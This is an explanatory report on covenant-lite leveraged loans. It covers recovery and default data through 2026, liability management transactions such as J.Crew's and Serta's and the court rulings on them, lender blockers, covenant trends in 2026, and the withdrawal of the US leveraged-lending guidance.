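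Default and recovery rates also depend on whether an analyst counts distressed exchanges as defaults. Suppose 100 companies owe the same amount each. Two go bankrupt and repay 35% of their debt, and three complete exchanges that leave their lenders with 65%. Counting only the bankruptcies gives a default rate of 2% and a recovery rate of 35%. Counting the exchanges too gives a default rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 53%, although lenders lost the same amount.

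Emin and James studied only bankruptcies, while Moody's recent sample has more exchanges than bankruptcies. A covenant-lite borrower that avoids bankruptcy through an exchange would appear in Moody's figures but not in Emin and James's. The recovery Moody's records for it may not be final, because many companies that avoid bankruptcy this way default again.

### Whether fewer defaults make up for lower recoveries

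A lender's expected loss is the default rate multiplied by the share of the loan it fails to recover. Suppose 5% of loans with covenants default each year and lenders recover the 66% that Moody's found. The expected annual loss is 5% × 34%, or 1.70% of the amount lent. If only 4% of covenant-lite loans default and lenders recover 57%, the expected loss is almost the same, at 4% × 43%, or 1.72%.

The default rates in this example are illustrative, but the break-even point depends only on the recovery rates. If lenders recover 57% on covenant-lite loans and 66% on the others, covenant-lite loans must default about a fifth less often for lenders to lose the same amount.

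Lower default rates may have offset covenant-lite lenders' lower recoveries in the past. Emin and James point to S&P figures that show covenant-lite loans defaulting less often than others in the main US loan index. In 2009, covenant-lite loans defaulted about half as often as other loans. At Moody's long-term recovery rates of 64% for covenant-lite loans and 75% for others, covenant-lite lenders would have lost about 1.9% that year and other lenders 2.7%. Some of that advantage probably came from the strength of the first wave of covenant-lite borrowers.

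If a covenant-lite loan pays half a percentage point less interest, as in Emin and James's sample, the lender in the example must keep its expected loss to about 1.2% to do as well as a lender with covenants. At a 57% recovery rate, that means a default rate of about 2.8% rather than 4%. The lenders who accepted those margins either expected far fewer defaults among borrowers with reputable sponsors or saved a good deal on monitoring.

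If covenants make early default more likely, the lack of a covenant test may explain part of the lower default rate on covenant-lite loans. A company that would have broken its covenant, received a more expensive loan and failed might instead recover on its old terms. Lenders gain from these companies but lose on those that use the extra time to decline further, and no study has measured how many fall into each group.

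### Recoveries in 2026

Recovery rates have fallen far below both of Moody's averages, according to press reports of J.P. Morgan's research. *Credit market maths seems not to add up*, another Risk.net article, reports that recoveries on first-lien leveraged loans fell to 44% in 2025, the lowest since at least 2008 and below the average for high-yield bonds, which are supposed to be riskier.

Recoveries reported for 2026 are lower still. Swedroe, citing Bates, gives J.P. Morgan's average as 33% at the end of July, compared with 61% over the past 25 years. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026) cites a September report by the bank's asset management arm that put recoveries at about 36 cents on the dollar.

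Some of the fall from 44% may be due to a change in what is counted. The 44% includes distressed exchanges, and according to the Risk.net article, out-of-court deals of this kind raised the 2025 recovery rate by 9.5 points. Without them, the rate would have been about 34.5%. If the 2026 figures of 33% and 36% exclude these exchanges, recoveries may hardly have changed in a year.

The 2026 average also rests on few defaults. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Warns Leveraged-Loan Defaults Set to Double in 2027* (2026) reports 17 defaults by 17 November, worth almost $30bn across the loan and high-yield bond markets, of which only about $9bn was loans. One or two large failures could have moved the average considerably.

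Default rates for 2026 vary even more with the definition. J.P. Morgan's rate for leveraged loans was 1.96% in October. PitchBook's *Distressed & Defaults* put the rate below 1% in July. *Q1 LMT Covenant, Spread Changes Pre- and Post-Transaction, By the Numbers* (Miller, 2026) reports that Fitch's rate was 4.9% for the year to March, including 3.3 points from out-of-court debt restructurings by stressed borrowers. Multiplying PitchBook's default rate by a recovery rate that includes such restructurings would therefore greatly understate lenders' losses.

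J.P. Morgan expects the default rate, by its own measure, to reach 4.5% in 2027. Lenders would then lose about 2.9% of the amount lent if they still recovered 36%, compared with 1.8% if they recovered the 25-year average of 61%. René Canezin, the founding partner of Evolution Credit Partners, told Risk.net that at current recovery rates, loan margins made sense only if defaults fell to around 1%, and were otherwise about a percentage point too low.

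Missing covenants can explain only part of the decline in recoveries. In Moody's data, covenant-lite loans recovered 9 to 11 points less than loans with maintenance covenants. Even if every loan that defaulted over the past 25 years had maintenance covenants and none that defaulted in 2026 did, that gap would account for a third to two-fifths of the 28-point fall from 61% to 33%. The true share should be smaller, because many of the earlier defaults were already covenant-lite and part of the gap comes from differences in the loans' rank and in the borrowers who got each kind of loan.

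The timing also suggests that other causes lowered recoveries. Covenant-lite loans made up more than 70% of the loans that defaulted in the year to September 2019 and roughly 90% of those in Moody's recent sample. With a 10-point gap in recoveries between covenant-lite loans and loans with full covenants, that increase would have lowered average recoveries by only about 2 points. Recoveries on loans with full covenants have also fallen, from Moody's long-term average of 75% to 66%, a larger drop than for covenant-lite loans.

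Michael Gross of SLR, a private credit lender, nonetheless expects lower recoveries on private loans because covenants have eroded, and says lenders may have to discard the historical data, PitchBook reported in August 2026. *Loan investors brace for lower recoveries* reports that investors in syndicated loans had also been preparing for recoveries up to 30 percentage points below the usual 65–70%, and attributes this to more than a decade of weakening creditor protections.

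Creditor protections include more than maintenance covenants. Companies have less junior debt to absorb losses than they did in 2007, and borrowers have found ways to use the remaining clauses to move collateral away from existing lenders or lower their repayment priority. A maintenance covenant might have given lenders a chance to negotiate before some of those deals, but it would not have closed the gaps in the contract that made them possible.

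## How borrowers moved value away from lenders through the remaining clauses

Covenant-lite loans still limit what a company may borrow, pledge, sell and pay out. Since 2016, some struggling companies have used the exceptions to those limits to raise money against property that their lenders were counting on. Lawyers call these deals liability management transactions. Unlike a missed payment, they don't necessarily breach the loan agreement, because the lenders accepted the exceptions when they made the loan.

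### Baskets, carve-outs and definitions

*Weak Credit Covenants* (Ivashina and Vallée, 2020) distinguishes baskets, which allow a restricted action up to a set amount, from carve-outs, which allow a particular type of action with no cap. For example, an agreement might forbid new secured debt except for the first $100m (a basket) or except for second-lien debt (a carve-out).

The 2007 loan agreement for the buyout of the restaurant chain Outback Steakhouse had baskets for $100m of new debt, $40m of collateral pledged to other lenders, $35m of asset sales, $100m of investments and $50m of payments to owners and other claimants.

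Definitions can weaken a limit too. Outback's 2017 agreement took 1,733 words to define EBITDA, and the average agreement in the study allowed about twelve adjustments to the standard measure. After losing its large customer, the company from the first section owes $500m on EBITDA of $75m, a ratio of 6.67, so an incurrence limit of 6.5 stops it from borrowing more. If the agreement lets it count $10m of expected cost savings toward EBITDA, the ratio falls to 5.9 and the company can borrow another $52m, even though its actual earnings haven't risen.

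Private equity sponsors told Ivashina and Vallée that even they found it hard to predict which exceptions they would use. Some become useful only years later. A sensible borrower therefore negotiates for as many exceptions as it can get without raising its interest rate.

### What 1,240 agreements allowed

Ivashina and Vallée used data from Street Diligence, a company that breaks loan agreements into their individual terms for investors. Their 1,240 agreements date from 2011 to 2016, and about three-quarters were for leveraged loans. They measured each agreement's weakness by counting its carve-outs and baskets, including adjustments to EBITDA. The average agreement had 79 carve-outs and the median had 8 baskets.

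| Restricted action | Agreements with the restriction | Of those, share with a basket | Average total basket, as a multiple of EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledging collateral to others | 92% | 86% | 0.35 |
| New debt | 87% | 92% | 2.34 |
| Payments to owners and others | 81% | 70% | 0.24 |
| Asset sales | 73% | 71% | 0.39 |
| Investments | 31% | 44% | 0.23 |

On average, a company with EBITDA of $100m could add $234m of debt. Ivashina and Vallée estimated that 56% of leveraged borrowers owed more than five times EBITDA when they took out their loans, but 72% could have exceeded that level by using their baskets in full. Of the companies that started between five and six times, 76% could have exceeded six.

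These figures are upper bounds. Some exceptions cannot be used together, and others are harmless, such as permission to hold cash under a limit on investments. A company must also find a lender for the extra money. Because the sample contains few agreements from the early years, it is better evidence of which loans were weak than of how quickly loans weakened.

Covenant-lite loans had about 31 more carve-outs and two more baskets than other loans, after adjusting for other contract terms. Lenders who gave up the quarterly test generally also accepted looser versions of the remaining limits.

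### Buyouts and loans sold to funds

Buyout loans had about 30 more carve-outs than other loans, after adjusting for the company's debt. Among buyouts, agreements were looser when the sponsor had credit expertise, for example because it also managed CLOs. Loans that got substantial money from funds had about 20 more carve-outs and 1.5 more baskets. Agreements were tighter when the lead bank kept a larger share of the loan and so had more reason to read the terms closely.

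This seems to conflict with Becker and Ivashina's finding that loans with more fund money had limits about as strong as those on other loans, but their three-grade scale could have missed a difference of 20 exceptions. The later study, which has more loans and finer measurements, casts doubt on the idea that funds gave up only the covenant that required regular renegotiation.

Avoiding renegotiation doesn't explain the exceptions well either. If lenders had accepted exceptions so that a large group wouldn't have to vote on every request, loans with more lenders should have had more exceptions. They had fewer, after adjusting for loan size. Ivashina and Vallée favour Jeremy Stein's explanation, that investors were reaching for yield, and add that skilled sponsors took advantage of this. Loans in the weakest quarter by either measure paid over 0.4 percentage points more than those in the strongest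 quarter, or over $2m a year on a $500m loan. Lenders were getting something for the added risk, but the price alone can't show whether it was enough.

### J.Crew: moving the brand out of reach

The clothing retailer J.Crew, which the sponsors Leonard Green and TPG had bought in 2011, gave investors a chance to find out. It owed about $1.5bn, two-thirds of it in leveraged loans and the rest in unsecured notes, which ranked behind the loans. Sales were falling, and the company needed to refinance the notes. According to Ivashina and Vallée, it went about this in stages:

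1. From late December 2016, J.Crew used an investment basket and a carve-out to move $250m worth of the intellectual property behind its brand into an unrestricted subsidiary. J.Crew owned this company, but the loan agreement didn't bind it.
2. The brand was no longer part of the lenders' collateral, so the subsidiary could pledge it to someone else.
3. J.Crew used new debt secured on the brand to restructure the unsecured notes. Creditors who had been last in line now had first claim on its most valuable asset.
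4. In June 2017 it asked its lenders for an amendment that would clear the way for the new debt, and a majority agreed.

Ivashina and Vallée describe the lenders' vote as a surrender to coercion, so it doesn't mean that most of them liked the deal. J.Crew's loans lost roughly 10 cents on the dollar around the announcement. In September a group of creditors sued, complaining of a "secret 'trapdoor'" in the agreement, but J.Crew had completed the restructuring by the time the lawsuit ended in April 2018. The lenders had agreed to one of the exceptions nearly five years before J.Crew used it.

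Lenders had good reason to object to such transfers. If a company worth $300m owes its first-lien lenders $500m, moving a $100m brand to a subsidiary and pledging it to other creditors cuts the first-lien lenders' recovery from 60% to 40%.

Ivashina and Vallée then examined other companies' loans in the 15 days before and after J.Crew asked for the amendment. Loans with the weakest agreements fell by about half a percentage point, while those with strong agreements barely moved. Half a point is a large fall, given that most of these borrowers would never attempt such a deal. Share prices moved the other way, with a company's shares returning about one percentage point more relative to the market for every 30 extra carve-outs. However, the link between carve-outs and loan prices is only marginally significant, and the number of baskets had no clear effect on shares.

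An earlier draft, Ivashina and Vallée (2019), described this as the market's reaction to a court case, but the 2020 version ties it to the amendment, which came ten months before the lawsuit ended. A reaction to the amendment suggests that investors had underestimated what the contracts already allowed, while a reaction to a ruling might only show that a judge had surprised them.

### Serta: a majority moves ahead of the rest

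J.Crew took collateral away from all its lenders. The mattress maker Serta Simmons instead helped some of its lenders move ahead of the others in repayment priority, in a transaction known as an uptier.

Serta borrowed $1.95bn in first-lien loans and $450m in second-lien loans in 2016. The first-lien agreement required it to share repayments among the lenders in proportion to their loans, and Serta needed the consent of every affected lender to change that rule, a protection loan lawyers call a sacred right. But a simple majority could change most other terms, and the sharing rule had an exception that let Serta buy back individual lenders' loans through "open market purchases".

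According to Judge Andrew Oldham's opinion in *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C.* (2024), Serta made a deal during the pandemic with lenders who held a bare majority of its first-lien loans. These lenders voted to let Serta issue new debt that ranked ahead of those loans. They then lent it $200m with first claim on the collateral and exchanged $1.2bn of their old loans for about $875m of new debt that ranked next. Serta called the exchange an open market purchase and promised to cover these lenders' losses if anyone sued them.

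In the first-lien part of the exchange, lenders swapped $992m of old loans for $734m of new debt, according to Proskauer's *Finally Put to Bed*. They accepted only 74 cents of new debt per dollar of old loans because the old loans were trading far below face value and the new debt would be paid first.

Suppose the collateral were later worth $1.2bn. Under the old ranking, all the first-lien lenders, who were owed $1.887bn, would have recovered about 64%. After the exchange, the $1.075bn of new debt would be repaid in full, leaving $125m for the excluded lenders' $895m, or 14%. The participating lenders would recover 74% of their old first-lien loans, more than under the old ranking, even after writing off about a quarter of them.

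### The Serta rulings

Serta filed for bankruptcy in January 2023, and the bankruptcy judge, David Jones, ruled that the exchange was clearly an open market purchase. On 31 December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, unanimously reversed the ruling, as Octus' *Fifth Circuit Reverses Jones' Serta 'Open Market Purchase' and Indemnity Decisions* reported.

The appeals court held that an open market is "generally open to participation by various buyers and sellers". For these loans, that meant the secondary market, where investors trade loans after the original sale. Serta had instead negotiated privately with lenders it chose. On Serta's reading, almost any deal would have qualified unless the lender had been coerced, according to Restructuring GlobalView's *US Fifth Circuit Puts Serta Simmons Uptier Transaction to Bed* (2025).

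The court also struck the promise in Serta's bankruptcy plan to cover the participating lenders' legal losses, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* explains. Those lenders would therefore have to pay any damages themselves.

The one question the appeals court had left to the bankruptcy court was whether the exchange broke the sharing rule. Jones Day's *Houston Bankruptcy Court Holds Participating Lenders Liable for Approximately $400 Million* (2026) notes that the appeals court had already said the excluded lenders had a "strong case". The participating lenders argued that the rule covered only cash payments. On 7 July 2026 another bankruptcy judge, Christopher Lopez, disagreed. He pointed out that the agreement used the term "cash payment" elsewhere, and that the sharing rule had exceptions for some non-cash payments, which it wouldn't have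 needed if it covered only cash.

The participating lenders also said that the excluded lenders had no right to complain, because the excluded lenders had proposed a competing deal that would have moved collateral out of the loan. Lopez found no misconduct in that proposal and awarded $261m in damages. Interest at 9% a year for six years brings the total to about $400m. Aycock's *$400M Serta Ruling Offers Warning On Uptier Deal Risks* (2026) calls the award the largest yet in these disputes, and Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026) describes the case as the first successful court challenge to a common form of these deals.

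The ruling doesn't make every uptier unlawful. A New York appeals court dismissed a challenge to a 2020 uptier by the telecoms company Mitel because its loan agreement didn't require any other lenders to consent to the amendments (Jones Day, 2025). The excluded lenders in the two cases lost repayment priority in much the same way, but their contracts differed.

### Chewy, Envision and Revlon

In the Chewy variant, named after PetSmart's online business, the borrower gives up part of its stake in a subsidiary so that the loan agreement releases the subsidiary from its guarantee of the debt. In the Envision variant, named after a US healthcare company, the borrower combines several investment baskets to move a large part of its business into unrestricted subsidiaries.

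Borrowers can also use debt capacity to win a vote. Baird's *Three Faces of Creditor-on-Creditor Aggression* describes how a bare majority of lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon opposed its refinancing. The loan agreement allowed Revlon to take on more debt, so it issued just enough to friendly lenders to gain a majority. The old debt was trading at 43 cents on the dollar, but the new lenders took no real risk because Revlon promised to repay them in full soon after the deal closed.

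### Deals in 2026

Covenant Review, a research service that tracks these transactions, counted 11 of them in syndicated loans in the first quarter of 2026, about the same pace as in the previous two years. Miller reported that such deals made up two-thirds of Fitch's default rate in the year to March (3.3 of 4.9 percentage points).

The average margin on the new loans was 645 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the benchmark, up from 408. The 237-point increase was the largest on record, compared with 92 points in 2025. The larger increase would add nearly $12m a year to the interest on a $500m loan. If the benchmark rate were 4%, the company would have to cut its debt by about 23% in the exchange to keep its interest bill the same.

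The participating lenders also wrote much tighter agreements for themselves. On Covenant Review's scale from 1, the most protective, to 5, the average score improved from 3.53 on the original loans to 2.07 on the new ones. A "pick-your-poison" clause lets a borrower use the allowance for one restricted action, such as paying a dividend, for another, such as taking on debt. Four in ten of the original loans had this clause, and none of the new loans did.

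### Waste or rescue

These deals may keep a viable company out of an expensive bankruptcy, or they may let a failing one spend more of its lenders' money. Baird's article gives examples of each. In one, a company owes $100m and is equally likely to be worth $130m or $90m. A bare majority of the lenders lets it pursue a riskier plan that will leave it worth either $150m or $50m. In return, those lenders receive first claim on whatever is left.

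| Average value, $m | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority lenders, owed $50m | 47.5 | 50 |
| Minority lenders, owed $50m | 47.5 | 25 |
| Owners | 15 | 25 |
| Whole company | 110 | 100 |

The owners and the majority both gain, so the plan goes ahead even though it destroys $10m of value.

But a deal with a chosen majority can also do good. In another of Baird's examples, a company is worth $100m and owes the same amount. A new project would make it worth either $270m or $50m, and half the lenders agree to it in exchange for half the shares. The other half are owed $50m, so they get their money back either way. The company's average value rises to $160m. An outsider would struggle to tell the two deals apart in advance, which is one reason Baird doesn't want judges to ban deals just because some lenders lose.

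Baird also thinks plans that destroy a lot of value are rare, because a company in trouble can't change its business quickly, and the majority lenders will probably end up owning it if the plan fails. When money only passes between lenders, a lender with a diversified portfolio will win in some deals and lose in others, and can charge for the risk in advance. He thinks the larger waste is what lenders spend trying to take value from each other and guarding against it. The Serta lenders fought in court for six years over how to divide value among themselves.

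The argument that gains and losses cancel out holds only if lenders are equally likely to be on the winning or the losing side. Baird concedes that they aren't. Much of the money comes from passive investors such as CLOs, which often can't put new money into a troubled company. He replies that these passive investors can sell their loans to more active ones, and that they benefit from the active investors' monitoring.

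CLO managers may also be right not to study the contracts closely, though the case for this is weaker than it was. If 3% of loans default and lenders recover 80%, the expected loss on a $10m loan is $60,000, which wouldn't pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. At the 36% recovery that J.P. Morgan reported in 2026, the expected loss is $192,000, though fights over priority cause only part of either loss.

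The J.Crew evidence counts against Baird on the empirical question of whether lenders charge enough for the risk. Loan prices fell in June 2017, which would not have happened if investors had already allowed for what the contracts permitted. But that evidence is from 2017, and lenders may price the risk better after nine years of such deals.

Both companies eventually filed for bankruptcy. J.Crew filed in May 2020, less than three years after its lenders approved the amendment, and Serta filed about two and a half years after its exchange. Both kept operating in the meantime, and Serta had raised $200m and cut its debt. J.Crew filed during the pandemic, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence of whether the 2017 deal could have worked. Judging whether the delay was worthwhile would require knowing what the companies would have been worth in an earlier bankruptcy.

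### Clauses that survive without their force

Serta's sharing rule had the strongest protection in the agreement, since no majority could remove it. The participating lenders left it in place and relied on the term "open market purchase" in another section. The agreement never defined that term, though it set out in detail how Serta could buy back loans in a Dutch auction, in which the lenders willing to accept the lowest price sell first. The sharing rule also didn't settle who ranked first, so a majority could vote to let other debt move ahead. J.Crew's lenders had limits on investments and a claim on the brand, but a single transfer under an exception put the brand out of reach of both protections.

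To judge a restriction, a lender therefore has to know not only whether the agreement contains it but also how much the exceptions allow in total, whether the borrower can combine them, which subsidiaries the agreement binds, and how many votes it takes to change each related term.

Deleting every exception would block useful transactions. A healthy company with spare cash may want to buy back debt from a lender who wants to leave, which makes the remaining loans safer. Without investment baskets, a company would need its lenders' permission for ordinary expansion. Cleary Gottlieb expects the Serta decision to affect how lenders draft buyback clauses. The Dutch auction in Serta's agreement is one model. It let the company buy back loans at a discount but required it to invite every lender to sell.

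## Whether lost protections come back

Lenders stopped making covenant-lite loans in 2008 and were making them again by the end of 2009. Gareth Eagles, a London lawyer who writes about large buyout loans, thinks lost protections don't come back. In White & Case's *One way or another* (2025), he recalls that when he qualified in 2005, a typical buyout loan had three or four maintenance covenants. Many lenders expected the financial crisis to restore the protections lost during the boom years. Instead, deals mostly stopped, and when they resumed, the legal terms were close to what they had been before the crisis.

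Like Jeremy Stein, Eagles argues that investors can measure a loan's price more easily than the value of its clauses. When money is scarce, he says, lenders therefore raise the price or stop lending before they tighten the contract, and any tightening is small, brief and limited to a few terms. He argues from experience, mainly of European deals. The US market has since had several shortages of money, a run of painful losses and a warning from regulators about covenant-lite loans, which provide plenty of evidence for testing his argument.

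### Tighter terms in 2022 and 2023

New US loans became more protective of lenders when interest rates rose in 2022. *Loan Covenant Trends April 2026* (Miller, 2026) gives Covenant Review's quarterly averages. The first two rows of the table are multiples of EBITDA. The second row covers unrestricted subsidiaries, the kind of company that J.Crew used to move its brand away from its lenders.

| Terms of new loans | Q1 2022 | Q3 2022 | Q1 2023 | Q1 2024 | Q1 2026 |
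|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New debt allowed from the first day | 3.05 | 2.12 | 1.68 | 2.91 | 3.32 |
| Investment allowed in unrestricted subsidiaries | 1.98 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 2.14 | 2.31 |
| Loans with no cap on cost savings added to EBITDA | 44% | 8% | 45% | 48% | 32% |

A company with EBITDA of $100m could add $305m of debt under the average agreement of early 2022, $168m under that of early 2023, and $291m under that of early 2024. Terms tightened much more than Eagles allows for, but he is right that the tightening didn't last. The 8% share is probably based on very few loans, since it was back at 42% in the next quarter.

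Although baskets became smaller, maintenance covenants did not return. Risk.net's *Investors uneasy as cov-lite terms endure* reports that speakers at a London conference on 19 October, most likely in 2023, said covenant-lite loans still dominated after 18 months of rising rates.

### What investors tightened in 2026

Banks sometimes have to change a loan's price or terms while selling it, which the market calls flex. In March 2026, fears about the war in Iran and about AI's effect on software companies brought the market close to a standstill. Miller reports that investors forced tighter terms on all eight new loans that Covenant Review scored that month. In February, 61% of loans had sold without any such change.

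The chemicals company Arclin made the largest concessions. It raised the interest margin on a $1.4bn loan, sold the loan at a deeper discount, and added protections against deals like those of J.Crew, Serta and Chewy. It also capped adjustments to EBITDA at 25% and dropped a "high-water mark" clause, which sizes baskets by the highest EBITDA the company has reached, even if earnings later fall. Arclin's documentation score fell from 4.5 to 3.8 on Covenant Review's scale, where 5 is the least protective. Miller's list of changes includes no maintenance covenant.

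However, the average score of the loans sold in March was 3.84, weaker than February's 3.66. Terms tightened by an average of 0.19 points during the March sales and 0.06 points in February, so the March loans must have started at about 4.03 and the February ones at about 3.72. Borrowers had opened with more aggressive drafts in March and given back only part of the difference. Eagles describes a routine in which the sponsor knows which clauses will draw complaints, gives way on as many as it must, and still gets slightly better terms than last time. A high rate of flex is therefore evidence that investors are resisting, but their protections may still be weakening.

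The resistance soon weakened. By May, banks were enlarging loans to meet demand, and the insurance broker Alliant nearly tripled one to $1.35bn within hours and cut its cost, according to Mint's *Red Hot Demand for Risky US Dollar Loans Brings Bigger Deals*. Conditions turned again in June. LSTA's *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026) reports that scores improved modestly over the second quarter, but that wide EBITDA adjustments and broad baskets stayed in the documents while lenders focused on closing specific loopholes.

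*Debt Download* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's monthly newsletter, reported that the average score weakened from 3.69 to 3.96 in the third quarter. The research firm Octus, which uses its own five-point scale, rated 57% of loans weak or very weak, up from 45% in the second quarter.

### October 2026

In October, 24% of the loans that Covenant Review scored sold without investors tightening any tracked term, down from 53% in September, according to Goodwin's newsletter. The newsletter calls this the lowest share since September 2022, which can't be right if Covenant Review's figure of zero for March 2026 is correct.

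The average price of a new loan to a company rated B also rose, from 3.29 to 4.03 percentage points above the benchmark rate, which adds $3.7m a year to the interest on a $500m loan. But during sale, banks cut the price on 11 loans and raised it on only eight. They had presumably set higher prices from the start while modelling the documents on the loose deals of the third quarter, so investors had more to object to in the documents than in the price.

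Goodwin doesn't list the terms that investors tightened, so Arclin's concessions in March are the best available guide. Nothing in the newsletter suggests that maintenance covenants returned, and Covenant Review's monthly tables don't include them. A loan could have none of the loopholes in those tables and still be covenant-lite. The evidence from October therefore concerns the size of the exceptions, and possibly blockers, but not the quarterly maintenance test.

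It is also unclear how long the pressure will last. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time since 2023, and two of its twelve voting policymakers wanted another rise in October. This should keep money tighter than it was in the spring. But investment firms had about 286 credit lines open to buy loans for new CLOs, close to a record, according to The Business Times' *Money managers including KKR get ready to snatch up bargain leveraged loans*. CLOs own about two-thirds of the market. If their managers start buying because loans are cheap, borrowers will again be able to refuse lenders' demands.

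### Blockers after J.Crew, Serta and Chewy

Past losses have had a more lasting effect on loan terms than tight credit. After a borrower uses a gap in its loan agreement, lenders ask for a clause, known as a blocker, that closes the gap in later loans. Blockers have been named after J.Crew, Serta and Chewy. These clauses were rare or unknown before the deals that prompted them.

By February 2025 lenders were insisting on all three, even though they were competing hard to lend and accepting lower rates and dividends paid with borrowed money. Bloomberg's *Private Equity Gets Pushback on Attempts to Strip Investor Protections* (2025) names three borrowers that had to restore the blockers they had left out: Ineos Composites, the roofing company Tecta America, and the restaurant franchisee Flynn Group. Investors still offered Ineos Composites more than three times the money it wanted, and it cut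 its interest rate. Lenders won these clauses in a borrowers' market, which can only be an exception under Eagles's account of drift.

9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) calls the three blockers "near-standard" in the first half of 2026. The shares in the table come from Covenant Review, which counts new loans separately from outstanding ones. The last column comes from Miller's *Lens on Loopholes Q1’26 Update* (2026).

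| Gap | New loans that closed it, Q4 2025 | New loans that closed it, Q1 2026 | Outstanding loans with it still open, 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.Crew | 76% | 83% | 31% |
| Serta | 71% | 75% | 34% |
| Chewy, fully open | – | – | 21% |
| Chewy, fully or partly open | – | – | 83% |

The last column lags the others because a blocker protects only the loans that contain it, and older loans stay in the market until the borrower repays or amends them. The two Chewy rows show that about 62% of outstanding loans restrict the release of a subsidiary's guarantee but still allow it in some circumstances. A lender who checks only for a Chewy blocker might count those loans as safe.

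The gains in early 2026 came from companies without a private equity sponsor. Among sponsor-owned borrowers, the share of new loans with a J.Crew blocker fell from 80% to 79%, and the share with Serta protection fell from 73% to 69%. Protections also vary widely by sponsor. Of Blackstone's 31 outstanding loans, 87% had the J.Crew gap, compared with 4% of Clearlake's 28.

### Why lenders can win a blocker but not a quarterly test

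A blocker costs most borrowers very little. If lenders to the company that owes $500m see a 1% chance each year that it will pledge its $100m brand to other creditors, a blocker is worth about $1m a year to them. If the sponsor would gain $30m from pledging the brand, the option is worth $0.3m a year to it, so a small cut in the interest rate should be enough for it to accept the blocker. A maintenance covenant is harder to get this way, because even a sound borrower has to keep passing the test.

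Blockers also suit a market of many funds. A fund can check for one by reading the agreement before it buys the loan, and the clause forbids an action without anyone having to watch the company's earnings or vote on a waiver. Sponsors also expect investors to ask for blockers, and Bloomberg reported that some were telling investors before the sale began that the documents included them.

The same features limit what a blocker can do. None of the three gives lenders any rights when a company's earnings simply fall. Eagles warns that lawyers who work from checklists of famous deals are always "fighting the last war" and may miss a gap that nobody has used yet.

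Borrowers have already begun to find replacements for one of the closed loopholes. After the Serta ruling of December 2024 narrowed the meaning of an open market purchase, sponsors looked for other ways to buy loans from selected lenders without making the same offer to the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of deals had aggressive exceptions that allowed this, up from 43% over the previous four quarters, according to Octus figures that Goodwin cites. 9fin found two sponsor-owned borrowers that had accepted a catch-all blocker against such deals, which would be harder to get around, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

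Lenders have also tried to protect themselves outside the loan agreement by signing cooperation agreements, in which they promise one another not to make separate deals with the borrower. These agreements don't need the borrower's consent, but competition among lenders can weaken them even when no borrower asks for weaker terms. LSTA reports that recent ones increasingly give the lenders that lead the negotiations more than the others get, and that those for the outsourcing company Foundever and the software company CDK Global put effectively no cap on the extra.

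### The US guidance on leveraged lending

Only regulators tried to bring back covenants in general. In March 2013 the three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, issued guidance on leveraged lending. They told banks to consider covenant protection when setting lending standards, and said examiners would look closely at covenant-lite loans. Elliot Ganz of the LSTA told SFNet's *What a Lender Needs to Know* that the regulators thought the market had become too aggressive and were concerned about the loans banks made to sell as well as the ones they kept.

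Some banks didn't comply, and in August and September 2014 the Federal Reserve sent several of them letters demanding immediate action. In November the agencies clarified, in published answers to frequently asked questions, that examiners would consider weak covenants together with the borrower's finances when rating a loan.

US agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the guidance counted as such a rule, but the agencies had never submitted it.

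On 5 December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the guidance and the 2014 answers. In their joint statement (OCC, 2025), the agencies called the guidance overly restrictive and said it had driven leveraged lending out of regulated banks. The eight general principles that replace it let each bank decide what counts as a leveraged loan and don't mention covenants. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its own version at that point, and Mayer Brown noted that whether that version had any legal effect was an open question.

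### Where borrowers went after the clarification

Some evidence supports the agencies' complaint about nonbank lenders. *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?* compares about 4,000 loans from US banks with about 400 from other lenders between 2012 and 2018. The data don't include the offers that borrowers turned down, so the paper infers them from the loans each lender made to other companies in the same quarter.

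After the clarification, companies that had last borrowed from a bank moved to nonbank lenders at a rate 60% higher than before, while nonbank borrowers returned to banks at a rate 25% lower. Nonbank lending grew by about $30bn. By the study's strictest estimate, bank borrowers became 37 percentage points more likely to choose a new lender, compared with nonbank borrowers, and moves to lenders offering covenant-lite loans accounted for 33 of those points. Banks also offered relatively lower interest rates, but these weren't enough to keep the borrowers that most wanted to avoid covenants.

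The clarification slowed the loss of covenants at banks but did not reverse it. In the study's simplest estimate, the share of offers with maintenance covenants fell by about 17 percentage points for bank borrowers and 39 points for other borrowers. The second figure is less certain because there were few nonbank loans, but the gap is wide. The covenant-lite share of the whole market kept rising. A rule that also bound nonbank lenders might have worked better, but no US regulator has tried one.

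Goodwin reported that by January 2026, after the withdrawal, investors were expecting higher debt and fiercer competition between banks and private lenders, and private lenders were agreeing to covenant-lite terms more often. Documentation scores in the third quarter were slightly weaker than in the last quarter of 2025, when the agencies acted. The scores cover only one year and swing from month to month, so they can't isolate the effect of the withdrawal, but there is no sign yet of covenants returning.

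### Borrowers that could not go elsewhere

Protections have returned most reliably when a particular borrower needed its existing lenders. Goodwin reports Covenant Review's findings on 12 companies that extended their loans in the third quarter of 2026, when terms across the market were loosening. Four paid the same margin as before or less, and their average documentation score weakened from 3.91 to 4.00 (a higher score means weaker protection). The other eight had to pay more, 5.02 percentage points above the benchmark rate instead of 3.57, and their terms became much tighter. Their average score fell from 4.16 to 3.35, and the amount of debt they could add without meeting a ratio test fell from 1.18 to 0.75 times EBITDA.

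Weaker borrowers paid more interest and also accepted tighter terms, which suggests that lenders were not simply trading covenants against interest. Terms tightened most for software and technology companies, whose lenders were worried about competition from AI. Lenders to software companies were also expected to ask for earlier repayment, according to Octus (2026).

The pattern is stronger still among companies in distress. Documentation scores improved greatly after out-of-court restructurings in early 2026, as they had in 2024, when the average gain was 1.56 points, and in 2025, when it was 1.33 points (Covenant Review, 2026). But by then the original lenders may already have lost money, and the better terms protect only those who took part in the new loan.

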